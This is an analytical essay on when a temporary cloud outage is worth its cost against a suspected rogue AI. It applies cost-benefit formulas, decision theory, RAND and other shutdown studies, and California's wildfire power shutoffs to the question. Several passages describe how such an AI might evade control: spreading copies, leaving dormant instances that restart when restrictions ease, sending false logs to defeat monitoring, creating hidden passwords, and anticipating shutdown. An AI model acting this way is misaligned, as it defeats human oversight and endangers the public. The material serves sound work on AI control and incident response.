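Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from people's choices about cars, jobs and medicines, where one person may die but society continues. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is equivalent to the death of every individual. It might be worse, because it would also prevent everything later people would have done.

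Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, used asteroid defence to check what Americans actually pay to avoid extinction. She estimates that US spending on it, generously counted at $3 billion, cut the chance of losing the US population over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. That is roughly $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark. Applying the same tenfold reduction to the worked example lowers its $1 million to $100,000 and moves the threshold to 1 in 700.

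This shows what governments pay, which is not necessarily what they should pay. Chevalier suggests that voters may find tiny risks hard to judge. Countries can also free-ride, since a country that deflects an asteroid protects all the others. A country that had to switch off its own cloud to protect the rest of the world would face the same temptation.

### The dismal theorem

So far L has been a fixed number. In his 2009 work on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that no fixed number is adequate for some catastrophes, a result known as the dismal theorem.

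In a simplified version, suppose a loss ten times as large is always one tenth as likely, so that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 trillion, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100 trillion, and so on. Each step adds another $10 billion to the expected loss. If the steps never end, the expected loss is infinite. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed.

Weitzman showed that ignorance alone can produce a fat tail. With only a few observations, nobody can estimate precisely how variable the world is, so extreme outcomes keep more probability than a bell curve would give them. He combined this with a standard assumption in economics, that each lost dollar hurts more as people get poorer, without limit. As outcomes get worse, the harm then grows faster than the probability shrinks, so society should be willing to pay almost anything for a little insurance. The theorem might seem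 to apply to a superintelligence trying to take over, since no one has ever observed such an attempt.

William Nordhaus replied that the result requires both a fat tail and no limit on how much a lost dollar can hurt, and that it would also justify unlimited spending against many other remote dangers. Robert Pindyck pointed out that once that harm is limited, a fat tail alone doesn't determine how much to spend. Weitzman himself set a minimum level of consumption and linked it to the value of a statistical life, which makes the answer finite but heavily dependent on the minimum chosen. Multiplying 8 billion people by $1 million similarly limits the loss, and the table of losses shows how much the answer depends on that limit.

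The theorem also can't help a decision-maker choose between waiting and a shutdown that might fail. If the shutdown works one time in five, four-fifths of the danger remains, and four-fifths of infinity is still infinity. Both options would therefore have an infinite expected cost.

### When there is more than one catastrophe

Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argued in 2015 that a society facing several possible catastrophes cannot judge them one at a time. Even if preventing each one on its own is worth the cost, preventing all of them may not be, because spending on one leaves less income for the others. If each of six catastrophes justified spending 15.8% of income to prevent it, preventing all six would take 64% of income, even if each 15.8% was taken from the income left after paying for the previous ones.

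One week's outage is too cheap for this to matter much. The connection that does matter is that an outage might set off a different catastrophe, for instance by blinding the people who watch for missile launches or new epidemics. Let q be the probability that the outage causes another catastrophe as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. C then becomes $0.22 trillion plus q × L, and the break-even probability becomes

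0.22 / (e × L) + q / e.

L cancels out of the second term. If q is 1 in 10,000, the threshold rises from 1 in 7,000 to about 1 in 1,600, and making L larger can never push it below 1 in 2,000. A supporter of the shutdown therefore can't answer this objection by saying that everyone could die, because that could happen with or without the shutdown.

### Pascal's mugging

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky described a thought experiment he called Pascal's mugging, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom later rewrote as a dialogue. An unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward in return. Pascal doesn't believe him but can't say that the chance of being paid is exactly zero, so the stranger raises the promised reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

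Critics say that the case for a shutdown works in the same way. If L includes the 10 million billion people who might one day live on Earth, an estimate Bostrom has used, and each life is valued at $1 million, the threshold falls to about 1 in 9 billion. At that threshold, a baseless warning by telephone could be enough to get the cloud switched off.

The simplest reply is to leave future people out of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only people alive today, already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think an argument based on the far future would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation, and that democratic governments cannot use it. But leaving out future people does not fully escape Pascal's mugging, because 1 in 7,000 is still a small probability and someone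 has to guess it.

Philosophers have three more general replies. One is to put a ceiling on value, so that beyond some point a bigger loss barely counts as worse. The mugger can then keep raising his offer without effect. The drawback is that, near the ceiling, the death of 80 billion people counts as hardly worse than the death of 8 billion.

Others would ignore probabilities below some cut-off. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, because a man of 56 had about that chance of dying in the next day and did not worry about it. By his standard, the break-even probability for a week's outage, 1 in 7,000, is just large enough to consider, while the one for a day's outage, 1 in 50,000, is too small. Modern defenders such as Bradley Monton prefer a much lower cut-off. Any cut-off has trouble with risks that can be divided into smaller ones. A danger of 1 in 1,000 per year is about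 1 in 52,000 per week, so a government that used Buffon's cut-off and assessed the danger one week at a time could ignore it indefinitely.

The remaining reply is to accept the conclusion. Hayden Wilkinson defends it, and Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard it is to avoid. Swapping a certain benefit for a slightly less likely but vastly larger one seems to be an improvement. Enough swaps of this kind lead to a minute chance of something astronomically good. Anyone who rejects that result has to refuse one of the swaps or deny that a series of improvements is an improvement.

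Even someone who accepts this doesn't have to do what the mugger asks. There is also a tiny chance that the outage destroys an AI that would have saved just as many people, and someone calculating expected value has no reason to count only the mugger's story.

### Deciding without probabilities

If nobody can put a sensible number on p, a decision rule that doesn't need one may appeal. The table shows the losses, in trillions of dollars, in four situations. In the last, there is no dangerous AI, and the outage itself sets off a catastrophe that kills everyone.

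| | Real danger, shutdown works | Real danger, shutdown fails | No danger, ordinary outage | No danger, outage kills everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shut down | 0.22 | 8,000.22 | 0.22 | 8,000.22 |
| Wait | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |

Under the maximin rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here the rule favours waiting, even though it sounds cautious. The worst outcome of waiting is 8,000, and the worst outcome of shutting down is 8,000.22, because a shutdown can fail. Maximin would favour the shutdown only if the shutdown were certain to work and could not itself kill on the same scale.

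Minimax regret measures how much worse each choice turns out than the best one available in the same situation, and picks the option whose greatest possible shortfall, or regret, is smallest. Without the last column, the rule favours shutting down, because the greatest regret is 7,999.78 from waiting and only 0.22 from shutting down. Adding the last column raises the greatest regret from shutting down to 8,000.22, so the rule favours waiting, however far-fetched that column is. If the catastrophe were smaller, the outage would not have to kill everyone to reverse the advice. With L at $13.3 trillion, a conceivable outage that killed 13 million people would be enough.

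Lashkari raises the possibility of a less extreme rule for Jones's model, in which the decision-maker considers a range of probabilities and prepares for the worst of them. Suppose p could be anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. At 1 in 100, the expected cost is $80 trillion for waiting and $64.22 trillion for shutting down, so the rule favours shutting down. But if the outage might also have up to a 1 in 400 chance of killing everyone, that adds $20 trillion to the cost of shutting down, and the rule favours waiting. This rule is more reasonable than maximin because far-fetched dangers count for little. Somebody still has to decide which probabilities are too high to take seriously, and the answer depends on that choice.

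The precautionary principle comes in several strengths. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is sensible, but we still have to calculate whether a measure is cost-effective. Stronger versions call for precautions against any activity that may cause serious harm, even if the connection is unproven. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that these versions forbid everything, including the precautions. In the case of a suspect AI, letting it run may cause serious harm, but so may a shutdown that cuts off a hospital's records.

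The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to defend the principle by limiting when it applies. He argues that it is reasonable to prepare for the worst when there are no reliable probabilities, people care little about what they could gain beyond a safe minimum, and the alternatives could have intolerable outcomes. A total cloud outage fails his test because it could kill people and still not stop the AI, so it offers no safe minimum. An outage that kept hospitals, emergency calls and military warning systems running would come closer to passing, but it would also have to stop the AI.

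## Whether an outage would stop the AI: RAND's study of a global internet shutdown

The worked example assumes that an outage prevents the catastrophe one time in five when the danger is real. There is no data on this, because nobody has tried to stop a superintelligence. The closest thing to a test is a desk study from RAND, a US research organisation. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do about an AI that had spread around the world, and finds no option likely to be reliable.

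The scenario is close to the worst case. The AI is deeply embedded in important systems, can survive without human maintenance and has goals that lead it to threaten people on a large scale. Copies are running in many countries or soon will be. The authorities have already concluded that a catastrophe is likely and imminent, so p is high and the only question is which response would work.

Vermeer considers only measures that could reach the whole world and that the US might carry out quickly on its own. This excludes local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, although he thinks they would probably be critical to any overall strategy. He examines three options: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, defensive AI and a global internet shutdown.

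The electromagnetic pulse would come from nuclear weapons detonated in space and would damage electronics and power grids on the ground. It might take about 150 detonations to cover a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse. Even then, the walls of data centres might protect the machines inside. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate.

Defensive AI could be "digital vermin", which would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, or "hunter/killer AI", which would track down the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks these are more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative, and a hunter that people could reliably control might lose to an opponent with no such limits. People could give the hunter whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI had to scavenge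 for computing power. This would be the hunter's main advantage, and a cloud outage would remove it.

### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown is the option most like a cloud outage, but it affects the AI differently. A cloud outage stops the machines in data centres, while other computers stay running and connected. An internet shutdown cuts the connections but leaves the machines on, so each copy of the AI could keep running where it was but would struggle to spread or coordinate with the others. In either case, a hospital that keeps its records in a distant data centre would lose access to them.

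The shutdown would work only if the US could control many organisations at once, including a good number abroad, and they acted fast. The AI would also have to be unable to find another way to communicate. This last assumption is the least plausible, because the internet has few central points of failure. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, satellites and the private networks of large companies. Vermeer considers a complete physical disconnection impossible on any useful timescale. Less drastic methods would mostly disable conveniences for people, such as website names, and a capable AI could probably manage without them.

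Vermeer gives no probabilities, but a 0.2 chance of success looks too high for the scenario he describes. If an internet shutdown worked one time in 50 and cost 30% of a week's world output, or $0.67 trillion, the break-even probability would be about 1 in 240.

His pessimism applies much less to an AI that has not yet spread. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes shutting down an AI confined to data centres as technically relatively straightforward. It also suggests ways to keep an AI confined, such as stricter identity checks on customers of cloud providers and online financial services. These measures would raise e without switching anything off.

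### Hurting the AI more than the people fighting it

The most useful part of Vermeer's paper is his test for an electromagnetic pulse attack, which must do more damage to the AI's ability to threaten people than to people's ability to keep responding. He describes a similar trade-off for the internet shutdown. Engineers, police and armies use the internet to find the AI, warn one another and agree what to do, but after a shutdown they would have to hunt down the remaining copies of the AI without the internet.

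This affects how to estimate e. Responders can still fight the AI by other means without an outage, so the estimate should compare their chances of success with and without one. Suppose they would stop the AI 10% of the time with a working internet and 30% of the time with an outage. The outage then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 90% to 70%, and the break-even probability is 1 in 7,000, as in the worked example. But if they would have succeeded 35% of the time with a working internet, the same outage raises the chance of catastrophe from 65% to 70%, and no value of L can justify it.

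For an outage to work, responders also have to notice the danger in time, get the order carried out before the AI escapes, reach every machine that matters, and remove the AI before services return. If each step has a two-in-three chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded, multiplying the four chances gives about 0.2, the worked example's value for e. That value requires better-than-even odds at every step, so it is less pessimistic than it may look. If the chance of removing the AI is only 1 in 10, e falls to 0.03 and the break-even probability rises to about 1 in 1,100.

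Besides noticing that something is wrong, responders have to know what is causing it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attributing the attack correctly emerged as a key need. An outage would do just as much damage if it were ordered against the wrong AI, or if the attacker were a foreign government.

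Sienicki and Sienicki point out that switching off an AI may not stop what it has already started. For example, if a factory has made something dangerous on the AI's instructions, that product will still exist after the AI is off.

### Why "temporary" is an assumption

Supporters of an outage promise to restore the cloud after a few days or weeks, but whether they can depends on what has happened to the AI. Vermeer writes that an internet shutdown would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI, and that people would have to eradicate it by some other means.

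In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher, a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper, builds a plan around the distinction between containment and neutralisation. Containment takes away something the AI needs to operate, such as data centres, networks or electricity. Neutralisation ends the threat. He argues that restoring services before the AI is neutralised "resets the clock", because the AI can start up again nearly as dangerous as before, perhaps having learned from the failed attempt to stop it.

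How long it takes to neutralise an AI would depend on what kind it is. In what Gruetzemacher calls accidental loss of control, no AI is working against people. Automated systems might be reacting to one another too fast for anyone to intervene, as in a stock-market flash crash. Disconnecting them from one another may be enough to stop this, and services could return quickly. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for these cases, like the rules that halt share trading when prices plunge.

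An adversarial AI would be much harder to remove. It might leave dormant copies on household devices, set to restart when news reports showed that restrictions were easing. If it was still running, it might deceive or persuade the people sent to remove it. These are thought experiments, and nobody knows how likely they are. But a week without any sign of the AI would be weak evidence that it was gone, since an AI waiting for the cloud to return would look much the same as one that had been removed.

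The only sure way Gruetzemacher describes to neutralise such an AI is to leave some of the containment in place indefinitely. Replacing the computers and network equipment would almost certainly work, but he doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was already approaching an existential scale.

Whoever orders the outage therefore can't be sure how long it will last, so C should include the chance of a long one. On the middle estimates, a week costs $0.22 trillion and a month costs $1.9 trillion. If there is a one-in-four chance that neutralisation takes a month and otherwise it takes a week, the expected cost is $0.64 trillion, which raises the threshold from 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 2,500.

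In this calculation, the huge value of L makes an outage easy to justify but also very hard to end. Suppose that engineers have searched for a week and think there is a 1% chance that a copy has survived and would go on to cause the catastrophe. Another week of searching would halve that chance and cost another $0.22 trillion. Halving a 1% risk of losing $8,000 trillion is worth $40 trillion, so the cloud should stay off. By this reasoning, it should return only when the chance of a dangerous surviving copy is below about 1 in 18,000, and it is hard to imagine a search that could make engineers that confident. Even if each further week cost $0.5 trillion, the chance would have to fall below 1 in 8,000.

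Restoring services in a limited form might avoid this. Gruetzemacher suggests that machines should restart in a "safe mode" for checks, and that power could return while networks stay off. A hospital could then use any records stored in its own building, but not those in the cloud.

### Matching the response to the danger

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes, each roughly ten times as severe as the one before. Class 0 includes anything up to shutting down a single data centre. Class 1 measures restrict important infrastructure, such as by switching off cloud regions or parts of the network, so a broad cloud outage belongs here. Class 2 measures shut down power and industry, and could harm billions of people by interrupting supplies of food, water and medicine.

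Gruetzemacher's rule is that the trigger for each class should roughly match the damage that class would cause. A government would switch off cloud regions only to prevent about as much harm as losing them would cause. This is the break-even formula with p and e both set to 1, so it assumes that the danger is certain and that the outage would work. If an outage works one time in five, the harm has to be at least five times C even when the danger is certain. If there is also only a 1% chance that the danger is real, the harm has to be at least 500 times C. Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves detection and verification out of his framework. He says that Class 2 measures need extremely high confidence, but concedes that such confidence may not come quickly.

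*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), arranges the possible responses on a finer scale, a six-step ladder from monitoring an AI to cutting off its electricity. It covers the local measures that Vermeer left out, but only within the United States.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Monitor the AI | Its developer or the firm using it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching carefully enough |
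| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its passwords | Its developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Its developer | Copies are running on machines that the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Network companies and firms that rent out data-centre space | Many companies have to act, and one missed connection may be enough |
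| 6. Cut off grid power | The electricity company, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with a firm that licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it on rented machines. The AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and electricity companies, and sends the firm false logs, so monitoring shows nothing. Cancelling the AI's passwords fails because it has created others. The original developer can't help because the licence gives it no control over the adapted version.

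The failures would not be independent, because the AI could cause several safeguards to fail together. Colgan and colleagues explain that a capable AI could deceive its operators, falsify the monitoring and take over the computers that would carry out the shutdown order. An AI good enough to defeat one step is probably good at defeating the next, which is a reason for caution about the two-in-three chances used earlier.

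### Why grid power is a weak backstop

Colgan and colleagues call cutting the electricity "at best a weak backstop", partly because data centres have their own backup power. In two recent incidents, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. Regulators already rely on it. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on their generators and leave more grid power for air conditioning, according to *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026).

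Somebody also has to find the AI. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run it are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those that could have trained it. A court order could also take long enough for the AI to copy itself elsewhere, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026).

Colgan and colleagues concede that a shutdown is unlikely to work at all against an AI that can act before people can detect it and issue an order. They think a shutdown would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI running on machines that people can identify. The superintelligence in the worked example is very different from such an AI.

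These objections are weaker against a cloud outage that operators carry out themselves, because an operator can shut down its own machines whether they run on grid power or generators. The difficulty is getting every operator, including those abroad, to cooperate when any of them might think the alarm is false.

### Narrow or broad?

Axios notes that no single switch would turn off the strongest AI systems, because they run across many computers. But they use only part of the cloud, so a narrow shutdown would switch off only the data centres where the suspect AI seems to be running, and most hospitals and banks would stay online.

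Suppose that the narrow shutdown costs $0.01 trillion and has an e of 0.19, while the broad one costs $0.22 trillion and has an e of 0.20. Compared with waiting, the narrow one is worthwhile above about 1 in 150,000. Extending it to the rest of the cloud adds $0.21 trillion of cost and 0.01 of effectiveness, so the extension is worthwhile only above

0.21 / (0.01 × 8,000) ≈ 0.0026,

or about 1 in 380. That is some 19 times the original threshold of 1 in 7,000, which compared the broad shutdown only with waiting. The table shows the expected cost of each choice in trillions of dollars.

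| Probability that the danger is real | Wait | Narrow shutdown | Broad shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.080 | 0.075 | 0.284 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.00 | 6.49 | 6.62 |
| 1 in 100 | 80.00 | 64.81 | 64.22 |

At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the broad shutdown is worth over a trillion dollars more than waiting. The narrow shutdown is better still, because it provides almost the same benefit at a twentieth of the cost.

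This depends on knowing where the AI is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it has already spread through the cloud. In that case, the narrow shutdown would fail and the broad one would have a 20% chance of working. The narrow shutdown's overall effectiveness then falls to 0.171, and the threshold for extending it falls to about 1 in 1,100. A little doubt about the AI's location therefore makes the broad shutdown much easier to justify. But if the AI has also reached household computers, neither shutdown is likely to stop it.

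The broad outage therefore makes most sense when the AI has spread beyond the data centres that people know about but still depends on the cloud. Gruetzemacher thinks that an incident too big to contain at one data centre would probably involve many copies or many cooperating AIs, so the response would have to go straight from one site to a great many. If he is right, shutting down two or three data centres would rarely be enough. However, a fast, narrow shutdown might prevent the AI from spreading.

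Speed is the main advantage of narrow measures. OpenAI wants to create "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. A developer could let software shut down the developer's own AI within seconds, because a mistaken shutdown would do little harm. Few governments would let software switch off the whole cloud, so a broad shutdown would usually have to wait for people to check the evidence and agree, and the AI could use that time to spread.

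Responders could start with the narrow shutdown and extend it only if they find the AI elsewhere. Gruetzemacher recommends this kind of escalation for adversarial AIs, with each step staying in place until responders have verified that the threat is gone. However, the narrow shutdown could warn the AI and give it time to react before the broad one (the off-switch game models how an AI might anticipate being switched off).

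### Preparing for an outage in advance

Most ways of improving e require knowing a lot about the AI, but hospitals can lower C without that knowledge by preparing to work without the cloud, whatever the reason for losing it. The preparations Sienicki and Sienicki list are independent fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and tested procedures for switching over. The fallback must not depend on the system that fails, so a second cloud provider would not be a fallback in a total outage.

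Gruetzemacher also argues that stockpiling food and medicine would indirectly reduce the risk from AI, because leaders are more likely to order a necessary outage if they expect the harm to be manageable. He thinks such preparation is more achievable than slowing AI development, which is politically contentious.

Suppose that, in the worked example, preparation halves the cost of a week's outage to $0.11 trillion. If a government would have ordered the outage anyway, the saving is $0.11 trillion. But if p is 1 in 1,000 and preparation persuades a government that would otherwise have refused, the expected cost falls from $8 trillion to $6.51 trillion. Most of that gain of about $1.5 trillion would come from changing the government's decision. Gruetzemacher offers no evidence that preparation would make leaders more willing to order an outage, although it is plausible.

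It could also lead to more outages. Halving C lowers the break-even probability to about 1 in 14,500, so a government following the formula would act on weaker alarms. If it ordered twice as many outages, their total cost would be the same as before. It would also stop some real dangers it would otherwise have ignored, but the public would mostly see more false alarms.

Preparing will get harder as dependence on AI grows. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming essential to running electricity grids, transport and communications, and that people will have fewer chances to step in as it replaces workers. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyberattacks they have struggled with ever since. They want safeguards now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

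At present, an emergency order to stop only the AI models would leave most hospital and banking systems running. If those models come to control water pumps and power lines, the same order could cut off water and electricity unless utilities can still run the equipment by hand.

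## Repeated precautionary outages: California's wildfire power shutoffs

The break-even formula compares one outage with one danger. A government that adopted a threshold would have to apply it every time an alarm sounded, and most of those alarms might be false. California's electricity companies have faced a similar decision many times. In dry, windy weather, they cut off customers' electricity so that their power lines can't start a wildfire.

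### Why utilities cut the power

In 2018 a power line belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies much of northern and central California, started the Camp Fire. It killed 84 people and did an estimated $9.3 billion of damage to homes alone, according to *Balancing Wildfire Risk and Power Outages through Optimized Power Shut-Offs* (2020). Power lines most often start fires when vegetation touches a wire. Strong wind makes faults more likely and spreads fires faster. Switching a line off is the only precaution that eliminates the risk of it starting a fire, rather than just reducing it.

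The regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), was wary of shutoffs at first. In 2009 it turned down San Diego Gas & Electric's request to cut power in fire weather. In 2012 it ruled that the company could cut power only as a last resort and had to weigh the harm to customers against the fire risk. It extended its rules to the other large private utilities in 2018. Shutoffs stayed rare until the autumn of 2019.

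### October 2019

PG&E cut off 735,440 customer accounts in a shutoff from 9 to 12 October 2019, and 967,700 in another from 26 to 29 October. An account is usually a household or a business, so the number of people without power was higher. CPUC's *Decision Addressing the Late 2019 Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (2021) puts the total for three utilities in October and November at 2,153,906 accounts, counting an account again each time it lost power.

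Estimates of the cost vary widely. Michael Wara, an energy policy expert at Stanford, used Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's outage-cost calculator to put the cost of the early October shutoff at $65 million for households alone, or $2.5 billion with small businesses included (News Sniffer's *California power outages could cost region more than $2bn, some experts say*). He left out large businesses because the affected areas were mostly suburban, rural or steep. Catherine Wolfram, an economist at Berkeley, estimated about $1 billion from a loss of 100,000 megawatt-hours, or $10 per kilowatt-hour (ExpertFile's *Economic cost of PG&E blackouts estimated at $1 billion*). The Manhattan Institute (2020), a free-market think tank, estimated $847 million to $1.69 billion.

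The break-even formula gives a rough test, with Wolfram's $1 billion as C. At the $10 million per life that US agencies use, the Camp Fire's deaths and damage to homes come to about $10.1 billion. Switching off a line stops it from sparking, so e is close to 1. The shutoff was therefore worth its cost if it had at least a 1 in 10 chance of preventing another Camp Fire. The other cost estimates that include businesses give thresholds from 1 in 12 to 1 in 4. Counting smoke, firefighting and other property would lower all these thresholds.

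PG&E faced different incentives. By its own estimate, it lost $13.8 million of revenue from all its shutoffs in 2019, whereas the CPUC had assessed $2.137 billion in penalties over the fires of 2017 and 2018. On those figures alone, a season of shutoffs would pay for itself if it had a 1 in 155 chance of averting another such penalty.

About 77,000 of the accounts cut off that autumn belonged to customers who depend on electricity for medical needs. *Co-exposure to planned power outages and wildfire PM2.5 and acute healthcare utilization* reviews research that has linked power outages in general to more deaths and more medical care for injuries, heat, cold, and heart and lung problems. Likely reasons include interrupted care and the loss of power to medical equipment at home. A cloud outage would leave most home equipment running but could interrupt care in many more places at once.

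### What the regulator found

The CPUC concluded that PG&E, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric had concentrated on the fire risk and largely failed to identify the risks of cutting the power, even obvious ones to schoolchildren and customers with medical needs. TURN, a consumer group, asked the companies for their calculations and reported that they had declared the benefits greater than the risks "without conducting any analysis". The companies barely contested this. According to the CPUC, they may have ordered more shutoffs than necessary as a result.

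The utilities had estimated p and L in the formula, but not C. The CPUC told them to quantify the harm to customers and to explain their threshold in a report after every shutoff. It also barred them from raising rates to recover revenue lost in shutoffs until they get better at weighing the harm. At 2019 levels, that would cost PG&E under $14 million a year, a weak incentive compared with a billion-dollar loss to its customers. The CPUC separately penalized PG&E $106 million for its handling of the autumn shutoffs, but deducted $86 million for bill credits that customers had already received.

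The problem continued into the next fire season. Courthouse News reports that in 2022 the CPUC proposed more than $22 million in fines because utilities had not explained their criteria for the 2020 shutoffs or given customers enough notice.

### Smaller shutoffs, with exceptions

PG&E's shutoffs affected more than 2 million customers in 2019, 653,000 in 2020 and 80,400 in 2021, according to Courthouse News. The number fell partly because PG&E installed more switches that divide a power line into sections, which let it turn off the dangerous part and leave the rest on. In June 2025 it cut off 16,223 customers. According to PG&E's *2025 Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Season Report* (2026), nearly 63,000 more would have lost power without such measures.

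The forecasts have become more precise too. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 15, 2026* (2026) describes how the company now decides when to cut power. It first checks for minimum conditions, including sustained wind above 19 miles per hour and relative humidity below 30%. Then, for areas as small as 0.7 square kilometres, it combines the probability that the weather will cause a power line to start a fire with the probability that such a fire would become catastrophic. It may also cut power where a fire is unlikely but simulations show that one would spread fast and burn intensely.

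In that July shutoff, PG&E warned 7,790 customers, then called it off for about a third of them and cut power to 5,186, including 151 with medical needs. Power returned an average of 3.6 hours after the weather cleared.

Large shutoffs still happen. PG&E cut power to nearly 70,000 customers in October 2026 (CBS News' *Nearly 70,000 PG&E customers lose power across California amid fire concerns* (2026)), and about 3,000 customers faced possibly losing power twice within days (CBS News' *PG&E eyes another Northern California power shutoff after weekend PSPS* (2026)). In Southern California Edison's area, shutoffs affected 34,000 customers in 2023, 137,000 in 2024 and nearly 526,000 in the first seven months of 2025 (LAist's *California's blackout dilemma* (2025)). Edison had added another 130,000 customers to its risk maps, and two wet years had left more vegetation to burn. Better targeting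 makes each shutoff smaller, but the total number of customers affected can still rise if the danger grows or the utility classifies more places as dangerous.

### Fires avoided

Crews inspect the lines before they restore power, and their findings help show whether the shutoff was necessary. After four shutoffs in October 2019, PG&E reported 662 cases of damage. Technosylva, a company that models wildfires, estimated that 560 of them would have started a fire if the power had been on, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia.

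Most of those fires would probably have been small. The Manhattan Institute reports that over 95% of the fires that utility equipment started between 2014 and 2018 burned less than ten acres. At that rate, fewer than 28 of the 560 would have grown larger. But that rate includes calm days, and utilities cut the power when fires spread fastest. The Manhattan Institute argues that the early October shutoff cost more than its expected benefit, even if all of PG&E's equipment was in poor condition and ten times more likely to cause a spark. Whether that is right depends mostly on how many of the 560 could have become another Camp Fire, which line inspections can't determine.

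More recent inspections have found much less. After the June 2025 shutoff, crews found two cases of damage and one hazard. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2025) simulates fires that might have started if the power had stayed on. One simulated fire burned about 64,000 acres and reached 340 buildings, and another burned 159 acres and reached 80. After the July 2026 shutoff, crews found nothing. That doesn't prove the July decision wrong, since a precaution against a danger with a 10% chance of occurring will usually turn out to be unnecessary.

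### Ninety-nine per cent accuracy and a thousand false alarms

A threshold applies to every alarm, so a fair test of it is how it performs over many of them. *Optimally Scheduling Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (2022) models shutoff decisions over a whole fire season, with a budget for the number of shutoffs. A utility that cuts the power on a moderately dangerous day has fewer shutoffs left for a worse one.

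For the AI version, suppose that a real danger arises on 1 day in 100,000. A detector checks the cloud every day. It raises the alarm on 99% of the days when there is a real danger and on 1% of the days when there isn't. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, the expected results are:

| | Real danger | No danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 0.99 days | 1,000 days |
| No alarm | 0.01 days | 98,999 days |

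An alarm therefore means real danger only about 1 time in 1,000, even though the detector catches 99% of real cases. The base rate, which is how often the danger arises, is so low that false alarms on 1% of safe days far outnumber real alarms.

The detector would raise 3.65 false alarms a year on average. If each one led to the week's outage in the running example, they would cost about $0.8 trillion a year, or 0.7% of world output. But 1 in 1,000 is well above the break-even probability of 1 in 7,000, so under the formula, shutting down is worthwhile every time. On paper, the policy prevents an expected loss of $5.8 trillion a year, far more than the outages cost.

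The public would see it differently, because in ten years people would live through about 36 outages, with a 96% chance that all of them would be false alarms. The chance of a catastrophe in that decade would fall only from about 3.6% to 2.9%, because the shutdown usually fails even when the danger is real.

### Is the formula wrong?

The formula is correct, but it compares the outage only with doing nothing. In the earlier example of a narrow shutdown costing $0.01 trillion, extending it to the whole cloud was worthwhile only if the alarm had more than a 1 in 380 chance of being right. An alarm that is right 1 time in 1,000 therefore justifies only the narrow shutdown. False alarms would then cost $0.04 trillion a year instead of $0.8 trillion. PG&E benefited in the same way from dividing its lines into sections. However, a 10% chance that the AI had already spread would be just enough to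 justify shutting down the whole cloud.

The inputs matter at least as much. If danger arises on 1 day in 100,000, the chance of at least one such day in a century is 31%, which many people would consider far too high. At 1 day in a million, an alarm would be right only about 1 time in 10,000, and under the formula it should be ignored. The policy's benefits exceed its costs only if real danger arises more often than about one day in 2,000 years, a rate too low for anyone to measure. Valuing lives at $100,000 instead of $1 million would also reverse the advice, because the threshold would rise to 1 in 700.

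The obvious remedy is a detector with fewer false alarms. Suppose a stricter detector raised a false alarm on 1 safe day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, but caught only half the real dangers. One in 21 of its alarms would be correct, and people might well take them seriously. The table compares the two detectors in trillions of dollars a year.

| Detector | Expected loss prevented | Cost of outages | Net benefit |
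| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive (catches 99%) | 5.78 | 0.80 | 4.98 |
| Strict (catches 50%) | 2.92 | 0.01 | 2.91 |
| Sensitive, but lost trust halves the effectiveness of a shutdown | 2.89 | 0.80 | 2.09 |

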